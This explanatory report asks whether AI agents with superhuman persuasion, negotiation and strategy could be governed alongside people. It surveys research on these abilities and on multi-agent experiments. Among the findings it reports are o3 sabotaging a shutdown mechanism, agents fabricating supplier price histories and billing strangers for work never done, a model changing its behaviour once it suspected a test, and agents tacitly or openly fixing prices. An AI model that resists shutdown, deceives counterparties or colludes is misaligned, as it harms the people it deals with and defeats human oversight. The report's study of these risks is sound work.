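# Could AI systems with superhuman social and strategic abilities be governed alongside humans?

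## What kind of world is the question about?

The question is about a world in which large numbers of AI systems themselves take part in markets, offices and politics, and bargain, persuade and plan better than the people around them. Could people and such systems live under one set of laws and institutions, and would people still have a say in how things went? No such world exists, though AI systems already write software and organise events with little supervision. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to argue about the parts that don't exist, but most work on governing AI concerns what companies and governments do with it.

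An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, with little human direction. A chatbot asked for cafés gives a list, while an agent asked to put on a poetry reading books a room, sends invitations and changes the date if the first one clashes with something. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the poetry reading to show that an agent settles dozens of matters that no person ever considers. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the host of the reading.

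Superhuman social ability means persuading, negotiating, building coalitions and reading others better than the best people do. For example, an agent negotiating a tenant's lease renewal might infer from the landlord's messages that the flat upstairs has been empty since spring and that the landlord dreads a second vacancy. It could then word its offer to get a lower rent than the best human negotiator would have got, while leaving the landlord feeling well treated. Superhuman strategic ability means predicting other decision-makers and planning against them better than the best people do. A large landlord's agent might forecast which tenants will organise and how the city council will vote on a rent cap, then stagger the lease dates so that no big group of tenants ever negotiates at once. It could do this without persuading anyone. Neither ability requires superintelligence, which Bostrom,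 Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, define as general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. An agent could negotiate better than any lawyer without being able to do useful work in a chemistry laboratory.

### What sets agents apart from people

Legislators have rarely had to consider that a person has one body, one memory and a life of some decades. An AI agent runs on weights, the billions of numbers that a model's training produces, and whoever holds the weights can start a second, equally skilled agent. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, which then pools whatever the copies learn. Patel gives this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, but copying agents is ordinary practice, and that is enough to upset any rule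 that depends on counting individuals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if digital beings had a claim to political representation, "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest.

Copies that share weights also share faults, so a trick that deceives one has a good chance of deceiving the others. Ten thousand favourable reviews from copies of one model are closer to one opinion than to ten thousand, even if each copy has its own instructions and memory. AI systems could also work much faster than humans. With enough computing power, Patel supposes, an AI chief executive could do millions of hours' worth of planning before a decision, and a human supervisor who insists on reading each step would slow the whole operation to human reading speed.

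An agent's operator can also edit it. The operator may replace the weights, rewrite the standing instructions and clear the memory while the agent keeps its name and its customers. This is a practical worry for a bank or a landlord that contracts with the agent, because a promise it makes today is weak evidence of what it will do tomorrow. *AI Identity* (2026), a comparison of human and machine identity, raises a related problem with checking who one is dealing with. A person's biometric features are stable, whereas an agent can respond differently to the same input twice, and a change of configuration can alter its behaviour between registration and action. Editing also gives people a kind of control over agents that they lack over one another, so long as the people who have that control know what to change.

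All this leaves agents without a fixed identity, and Arbel and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how quickly that becomes a legal problem. In 2030, a user lets an agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and many small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the one that approved the routing. It is unclear whether the original and its copies count as one agent or eighteen, and whether the others count as accomplices or tools.

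They answer that agents should be counted by their goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is content so long as either of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and pass her the money before a court can seize it. The law has to treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one. The principle seems right but very hard to apply, because nobody can yet determine an agent's goals from its weights, and two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

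There is little evidence on how current AI systems treat their own copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt described the machine as hosting their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. Another possible explanation is that the models were reacting to a more dramatic prompt.

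### When a crowd of agents is a society

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes four properties that a population of agents, however large, must have to count as a society. Each property excludes something familiar.

First, the agents must have individualised objectives, meaning that each pursues its own interest, or its user's, even where that conflicts with other agents or the system as a whole. These objectives may be identical, so a market full of profit-seekers qualifies. Three agents that plan, write and review the same piece of software do not qualify, and neither do a thousand agents that a company sets on one research problem, because they are a large team. Second, the agents must live under shared rules and governance that fix what they may do, what they can see, how disputes end and what follows a violation. Agents that trade and post across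 the open internet through whatever channels they find have no such shared rules or governance.

The third property, autonomy, means that the agents make most of the decisions themselves. Trading algorithms on a stock exchange are numerous, regulated and profit-seeking, but they execute strategies that people fixed in advance, so Lee and colleagues describe the result as a society of trading firms. The last property, scale and complexity, requires a large population whose dealings continue over time and produce patterns that no one could have worked out from the individual members. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. A chatbot with billions of users is large enough, but its conversations don't affect one another.

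Lee and colleagues think nothing yet fully has all four properties. Experimental groups of agents have formed conventions and divided markets among themselves, though mostly in small numbers or under tight constraints. The closest case in size is Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Observers cannot tell from its public record how far the agents decide what to post and how far their users' prompts dictate it, or whether the agents have stable objectives at all.

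Because the definition of an agent society includes rules, it excludes an ungoverned mass of agents. That may well be the case people have most reason to fear, so any inquiry into governing agents has to cover it too. The four properties also don't mention people or levels of ability, so thousands of mediocre agents with no humans among them could satisfy the definition. In the world this question is about, people live among the agents, and that world needs rules that somebody can enforce against the more capable party.

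### One power or many

Much early writing about superhuman AI pictured one machine, or one owner of a machine, dominating everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's general term for this is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. In a multipolar world, no single AI system, company or state can impose its will on the rest.

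A singleton and a multipolar world differ in how many powers stand at the top, not necessarily in how many agents live below them. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and Bostrom says a singleton could contain a huge variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does. So an agent society could exist under one final enforcer or in a multipolar world, where the rules hold only as far as the leading powers keep to them. Bostrom thought a singleton more likely than not in the long run, and saw considerable advantages in a good one, since it could stop arms races that separate powers cannot. The objection is that a bad one would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or set it a better example. His later paper with Dafoe and Flynn describes the dangers of having many powers. Developers may skimp on safety to be first, and countries that protect digital workers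 may lose business to countries that do not.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questioned whether advanced AI would be a single machine. It proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a wide range of services, such as translation, design, advice and security, as well as the development of new services. Agents would be one product among others. People would have superhuman advice and security before they faced a superhuman agent, and could choose among excellent options at a human pace while machines handled whatever needed a fast response. Drexler also expected that human and "computational" persons could live together under effective and minimally restrictive law, which is among the most hopeful answers to this report's question in the literature.

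A year later, in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) turned to agents with different principals. They call getting an agent to do what its principal intends a "vertical" problem, and problems among several principals whose wishes all count "horizontal" ones. Solving the vertical problem perfectly for everybody would still leave the horizontal ones unsolved. For example, a tenant's agent and a landlord's agent may each be entirely loyal and still fail to reach a deal. Dafoe and colleagues name four things that help: understanding the other side, communicating with it, making commitments it can believe, and institutions. As a reason for optimism, they note that if two players have two options each and rank the outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. However, this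 count of possible games doesn't show how often each occurs in life. Players with a common interest must also still settle who gets the larger share, and superior bargaining skill would be an advantage there.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the pessimistic case about a world of many powers in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, companies adopt management software because rivals that use it are faster. The automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, and drop human banks because waiting for them wastes time. Regulators lose the paper trail. The firms produce so many cheap goods that nobody can show a court any harm, and by the time people understand that the firms are not preserving the conditions for human life, it is too late to stop them. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep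 up, and it ends the same way. Competitive pressure produces this outcome whichever agent takes which step, so correcting or switching off one system may change little. This kind of loss of human influence, without any AI seizing power, is now called gradual disempowerment.

An automated firm that really served its shareholders might still fail to warn them where things were heading, because they might have told it to consult them less often to keep up with competitors that had stopped consulting. Participants at a 2024 research retreat expected whoever reduces human oversight to gain a competitive advantage, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance*. Drexler argued instead that the pressure to give up strategic decisions is surprisingly weak, because only tactical decisions need machine speed. That argument depends largely on whether strategy and tactics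 can be separated so neatly. If a rival's agents can renegotiate every supply contract in an afternoon, a board that takes a week over its strategy may find that the new contracts have already determined it.

### What it would mean for people to keep influence

Human influence could mean at least four things, and an arrangement can preserve one of them while destroying another. Each gives a test:

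1. Formal authority: do people hold the recognised right to decide?
2. Real authority: do people control what is actually decided? This may depend on who has the information.
3. Bargaining power: do people have something that others need, or can they refuse a deal and manage without it, so that others must offer them terms?
4. Reversibility: can people undo a decision, including the decision to delegate, at a cost they could bear?

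Patel's imagined firm passes the first test and fails the second. The shareholders still own it, but the AI managers know everything about the business while the owners know, in Patel's words, "roughly nothing". Workers who can strike have bargaining power but no right to run the company. Reversibility can depend on expertise as well as legal rights. A town that contracts out its waterworks can take them back after a year, while its old engineers still live nearby. After thirty years the contract still allows this, but the town has nobody who understands the pumps. In one version of Critch's story, governments likewise keep every legal power but find that they could use it only by fighting a civil war against the automated companies and the people who depend on them.

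Being well looked after is different from all four. In Critch's story, workers retire on generous packages and goods are cheaper than ever while humans gradually lose control. A ward with a kind and competent guardian may live better than most independent adults and still decide nothing. Some people would accept that arrangement, and people disagree about whether humanity should ever make a handover, a deliberate transfer of lasting decision-making authority to AI. But such comfort depends on someone else's continued goodwill, and evidence that people would have it is not evidence that they would have influence, or the reverse.

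All four tests concern people in general, so a world where a few hundred owners of AI companies keep real authority and everyone else loses it would count as a failure for nearly everyone. Any such world must also be compared with the present, where most people have a vote, a little bargaining power at work, and almost no real authority over the banks, ministries and companies that shape their lives.

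## How good are AI systems at persuasion, negotiation and strategy today?

In typed conversations with strangers, the best AI systems now change more minds than champion debaters. They beat trained business students at haggling over a price, and they forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters. But when researchers gave AI systems real money to start businesses, the systems mostly lost it. Nobody has measured whether an AI could hold a political coalition together for a year, an ability closer to the superhuman kind that would make such systems hard to govern.

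### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes an AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. Averaged across models and prompts, the chats moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

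Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times the training compute adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade most, and had it choose among at least twelve candidates at each turn. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, so strong persuasion may not stay limited to a few rich companies.

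Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction tested. "Be as persuasive as you can" produced a shift of 8.3 points, and telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values produced a smaller one. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%. The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better, since another model, which the researchers told to invent information, made more false claims and was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pressed for more and more facts starts making inaccurate claims.

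Early studies comparing AI with human persuaders disagreed, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. In many of these studies, the human persuaders also had little reason to try. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid them for success in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while a human or AI persuader pushed them towards an answer that might be right or wrong. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a paid human. The gap was wider when that answer was wrong, with 45.7% choosing it for Claude and 35.4% for the humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, and people whom Claude was trying to mislead got 55%. A second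 model, DeepSeek v3, had no reliable overall advantage over humans.

Those human persuaders were ordinary online recruits. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited debaters, who were much better persuaders, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the political issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how far opinions shifted, in percentage points, compared with those of people who had a neutral chat.

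| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters wrote more and used more facts, but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it exactly tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation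 to 12. So the AI apparently argued no better, sentence for sentence, than a well-prepared champion, and it won by saying far more in the same time. Its listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a final experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21. These stakes were small, and five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to nearly nothing. Even so, AI is better than both typical people and experts at persuading strangers by text. How it compares face to face, where standing and rapport may matter more, is still unknown.

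### Negotiation

A negotiator has to find a deal that is good for both sides and get a large share of the gain. If a buyer would pay up to £500 for a bicycle and the seller would accept £400, there is £100 of gain to divide, which negotiation teachers call the pie. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In 68 sessions haggling over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the pie on average.

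GPT-5 did less well in a job negotiation covering several issues, where a good negotiator gives way on issues the other side cares about more. The students, who had just received coaching in this kind of bargaining, took 54%. With only 40 sessions, that lead could be due to chance. GPT-5 was therefore better than trained students at haggling and roughly level with them in the more complicated task. Zhu and colleagues did not test professionals, but they cite earlier research in which such students performed about as well as professionals. OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

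Typical people may be no worse than AI at some kinds of bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same trading games and ended with similar total gains. Purpose-built statistical agents beat both by making aggressive offers, though the other players refused many of them.

Current models also have odd weaknesses. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of models bargaining over supply contracts agreed 99% of the time, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay lost them between a fifth and a third of the possible gains. All thirteen models in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) did worse when the other side's messages contained useful clues, whereas an agent with superhuman social ability would do better. Friendly messages led the models to concede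 too much, and the leading models' beliefs about their opponent did not improve over ten rounds.

AI models may be better at mediating a negotiation than at representing one side. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. An AI then interviewed each person in confidence and suggested a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted, as they did 87% of the time. People often hide their priorities from an opponent, but a mediator they trust can use that information. The experiment did not include a skilled human mediator, who might have done as well.

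### Games of alliance and deception

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so players must judge whom to trust. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning system, played 40 anonymous online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

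Cicero's victories were an early sign that AI could compete in a game with extensive negotiation, but they don't show that it won because of its negotiating. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) argues that much of this research concentrates on who wins and leaves the negotiation itself underexplored. A later system, *DipLLM* (2025), beat Cicero with 1.5% as much training data, but in a version of the game without messages. That result shows progress in planning, not in negotiation.

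Werewolf is closer to a pure social test. Some players are secretly werewolves, and the others must identify them through questioning and argument. Google DeepMind added Werewolf and poker to a public contest between AI models (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Google's own Gemini 3 models led the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. But the rankings compare models only with one another, so they don't show how any of them compares with a good human player.

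### Forecasting

Forecasting has much better human comparisons. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The AI team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

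On a second test, ForecastBench, several AI systems have probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems answered different, later questions. Many of those questions also concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the Institute also lists the age of the superforecasters' predictions as a caveat. The Metaculus result avoids this problem because both teams answered the same questions in the same months. Together, the two tests indicate that the best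 AI systems forecast about as well as experts. They forecast much better than typical people, whom ordinary language models had already overtaken in an earlier round of ForecastBench.

Predicting whether a company will file for a stock-market listing doesn't affect the company, but strategists have to predict how a rival will respond if they cut prices and how it will respond if they don't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI has matched or beaten the top humans at ordinary questions, and lists conditional questions like these first among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens.

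### Running a business

Running a business takes forecasting, bargaining and planning. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. GPT-6 Astra leads the table with an average final balance of $15,515. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company also describes how Claude Opus 5.5 gave suppliers made-up price histories and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

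Another problem with simulations is that a model may realise it is in one. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the research paper describing the test. It suspected that the customers and suppliers were fake, placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run a shop it believed was real.

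In December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 of real money per business and no human help. After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, but made no sales. One of the worst results on the *Make Me a Million-Bench* page is a printer of same-day funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost $503. In a similar three-day trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), none of the seven models earned any revenue. One of them, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it never did.

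Three days is very little time, and most human founders would also have spent more than they earned by then. Neither trial had a human comparison group, so they don't strictly show that AI is worse than the typical shopkeeper. But a competent shopkeeper would not bill strangers for work that never happened. In a more successful case, business boomed at a Stockholm café run by an AI agent, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), though curiosity about an AI manager may account for some of the customers.

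### Why politics may be harder

A persuasion experiment lasts a quarter of an hour and the two parties never meet again, whereas a politician works for years with colleagues who remember past dealings. Liu and colleagues found that memory mattered even over ten quiz questions. Claude started about 13 points ahead of paid human persuaders, but its success fell by about one point per question. Once a quiz taker had confidently seen through one of its wrong answers, compliance dropped from 73% to 61%, a loss that human persuaders did not suffer. If people are less forgiving of a machine that misleads them, keeping influence over a long political career would be much harder for an AI than persuading someone in a short chat.

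Reputation matters in the same way. In the contests between models that Zhu and colleagues ran, a model that lied more than its opponent tended to get a slightly larger share of what they were negotiating over, and it faced no penalty later. Suppose a party's negotiator wins a budget vote by bluffing a coalition partner, then needs the same partner next month for a vote on pensions. The skill at bluffing that helped in a one-off deal may now work against the negotiator.

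Feedback on political strategy is also slow. Researchers trained a model to choose persuasive replies using some 56,000 conversations, each with a measured change of opinion at the end. Land reforms and peace treaties are few, their results take years, and people still disagree afterwards about why they succeeded. An AI could read every history of them, but it could not practise them as it can practise conversation. It could practise in simulations, but the skills it learned there might not work on real politicians.

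These points are reasons to doubt a simple extrapolation from the experiments, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that AI could gain influence through scale, patience and personal data, without exceptional political skill.

The best-supported advantage of AI in persuasion is scale. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and an AI company could hold that many at once. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each person. They also note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Many of those users have consulted the same assistant for months about their health or work, so the AI would already be familiar to them. The obstacle is getting people's attention, because the experiments paid people to discuss policy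 for fourteen minutes and few would do it for free.

Patience matters because the effects of persuasion fade. If the effect of a conversation in March has mostly worn off by autumn, a persuader who can return every week has an advantage over one who has other people to visit. No one has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people tire of them.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that personal data makes AI systems more persuasive. The 2025 experiments found only a small effect, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings, including one study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better. But the 2025 experiments gave the models only a person's stated opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and political party. An assistant with access to ten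 years of someone's email would have much more personal information to use, such as which friend they trust and what they are ashamed of. The small effect in the experiments doesn't show that this kind of access is harmless.

### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories that human psychology limits how far anyone can be persuaded. If so, AI persuasion might level off not far above today's level. They also found diminishing returns, with each further gain of 1.6 points requiring ten times as much computing power. They estimated that combining the best model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. An effect that large could decide a close referendum, at least while it lasts.

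The 2026 experiments suggest that persuasion may be limited by how many factual claims people can take in. For both human and AI persuaders, each doubling of the number of claims added roughly the same amount to the effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 increased the AI's effect by about 4 points. If this pattern held, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims in one conversation, and few people could read that many, let alone weigh them.

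That would limit volume, but whether it would also limit persuasion depends on why volume works. Each claim may add a little weight, or most claims may do nothing and a long list may only improve the odds of including the one argument that this listener cares about. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. If the second is right, an AI that read people better could go straight to that argument, without needing speed or many facts. Current models' trouble with clues in negotiation suggests they are not close to this, but good salespeople commonly have this skill, so there is no obvious reason why AI could not acquire it.

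To show that AI persuasion has a ceiling, researchers would need to test each new generation of models on the same issues and the same kind of people, and find that the shift in opinion stayed flat while the models improved at other things. The result would have to hold under different methods, including training aimed directly at persuasion, and over months of repeated conversation as well as in a single sitting. Researchers would also have to allow for the limits of the opinion scale, because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up only five points, however good the argument. The results so far are not comparable in this way. The best ready-made model in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the average AI in the first two experiments of 2026 by 13.9, but the later two experiments used fewer issues and always gave the models the most effective instruction.

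Even if there were a firm limit on how much AI systems could change people's opinions, it would not limit their ability to negotiate or strategize. For example, a negotiator who can tell that the other side is bluffing gets a better price without changing anyone's mind.

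## What have groups of AI agents done when left to interact?

Groups of AI agents have settled on shared vocabularies, kept prices high without discussing them, and formed cartels and then cheated on them. They have also written more than a million posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but rarely replied to one another. Most of the experiments are small, with two to fifty agents. Moltbook is the only very large case, and humans were responsible for much of what made it famous.

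### Agreeing on a word

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game. All the agents in a group ran the same model, either one of three versions of Meta's Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A program repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five games, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group. Every group still came to use a single letter, and groups of 200 did so about as fast.

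When the only choices were Q and M, groups of Llama 3.1 agents tended to settle on M, even though an agent with an empty memory picked each letter about half the time. The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had tried M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M in 85% of cases, while one that had tried Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q in only 45%. This difference gave M a few more users, which made choosing M more likely to produce a match, which in turn led more agents to use it. A developer who tested agents one at a time before their first game would have found no bias.

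Ashery and colleagues then planted agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many were needed to convert the rest. In similar experiments with people, about a quarter of the group was enough. Among the models, the share ranged from 67% for Llama 2 to 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48. If agents in a real market were as easily led as the Llama 3 group, one persistent participant could change a custom that all the others had accepted. But nothing depended on which letter a group used, and agents might be much less willing to give up a custom that made them money. The models are also several generations old, and the agents met at random, with no friends or rivals to influence them.

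### Choosing company

Unlike the agents in the naming game, the fifty agents in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, November 2026) could choose whom to deal with. Each agent had a written personality, a memory that it kept itself, and three ways to communicate: a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The agents ran on the Chinese model Qwen3.5 and had no task. The researchers ran the experiment ten times from the same starting point, for about 70 hours each time, because most published findings about agent groups come from a single run and could be flukes.

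In all ten worlds, the agents contacted many others in the first hours and then dropped most of them. A few pairs kept talking, and pairs that stopped almost never started again. Some of the same pairs formed in several worlds, more often than chance or the two agents' sociability would explain. Similar personalities made little difference. Pairs whose messages had a strong and matching emotional tone in their first two hours were about 1.2 times as likely to last as the average pair. Of the 37 quantities the researchers measured, 32 stayed stable across the ten runs.

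When the researchers also swapped memories between agents, the recipient's behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the written personalities had nearly as large an effect. Anyone who can edit an agent's memory can therefore change how it treats everyone it deals with.

These results may depend heavily on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept more partners but engaged with their world only superficially. The finding that particular pairs re-form passed the strictest statistical test only in the main set-up. The agents also had nothing to compete for, so the study can't show whether such friendships would survive a conflict of interest.

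### Towns with laws and no police

Emergence World, built by the company Emergence AI, gave its agents plenty to fight over. Ten agents shared a simulated town where they could work, vote and pass laws, and also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, summarise what happened when the company ran five towns for 15 days from the same start:

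| Model running the agents | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stable government by discussion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | All ten survived, despite extreme violence |
| A mixture of models | Three survived |
| GPT-5-mini | All ten died, with little violence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | All ten died within four days, with extreme violence |

Each town ran only once, so chance may account for some of these differences. The towns had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. Emergence AI wanted to know whether agents would follow rules that nobody enforced, and some agents broke them.

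Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with enforcement added and ran it 79 times with Grok agents. When the software blocked criminal actions before they took effect, there was no crime. Punishment after the event worked less well. In one set of runs, a single agent received 54 of the 57 punishments, and punished agents typically committed another crime one hour of game time later. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them. Crime did fall among the other agents when a tamper-proof record made crimes easier to prove.

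In the last set of runs, the agents belonged to three organisations, and one organisation kept the records and cheated. It let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. The victims kept filing complaints but never struck back or proposed expelling any of the dishonest organisation's agents, though the rules allowed both.

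The worst offender's instructions had pushed it towards crime, so its indifference to punishment may be weak evidence about other agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the record-keeping system that performed best, which could have biased the results, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

### Keeping prices high

Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others, and it is tacit when the agents don't agree to it in words. In the standard example, two shops keep their prices high because each expects that if it cuts prices, the other will too. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to do this by trial and error, without being told to cooperate. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that companies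 would use them.

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits. Its instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a machine.

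The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. With the prompt that repeated the importance of profit, the firms earned close to what a monopolist would have. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned that lower prices usually sell more goods.

To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more, so the agents' written concerns about price wars helped keep prices high. The results held when the researchers added random noise, used unequal firms and, in the latest version of the paper, switched to the much stronger GPT-5.2. The main weakness is that the market had only a few sellers and used a mathematical formula in place of real customers.

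*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, because the cheaper of two sellers takes the whole market. The outcome depended on how a firm connected the model to the market. Agents that saw both sellers' recent prices and set a new price each period kept prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of how their own prices had performed, and every 25 periods they gave a range of prices for the software to draw from. When two of these agents competed, they drove prices down towards cost. When one agent of each type competed, one sometimes held a high price while the other regularly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost. A regulator who inspected only the model and its prompt could miss why customers were overpaying.

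Agents can also avoid competition by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms run by LLM agents could each sell several products, but they divided the market among themselves.

The customers in all these markets are passive. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with agents on both sides, to measure how much customers gain from such a market and how easily sellers can manipulate the buyers' agents. Customers' agents search for businesses, question them and sometimes negotiate before they pay, and the businesses' agents respond. A buyer's agent that could compare a thousand sellers in a minute might also break a cartel that human shoppers would never notice. However, the customers and businesses in the simulation are invented, so any gains might not carry over to real shoppers.

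### Cartels by email

When agents can talk to one another, they often fix prices openly. In the eight-round auctions described in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors, though its instructions had not suggested this.

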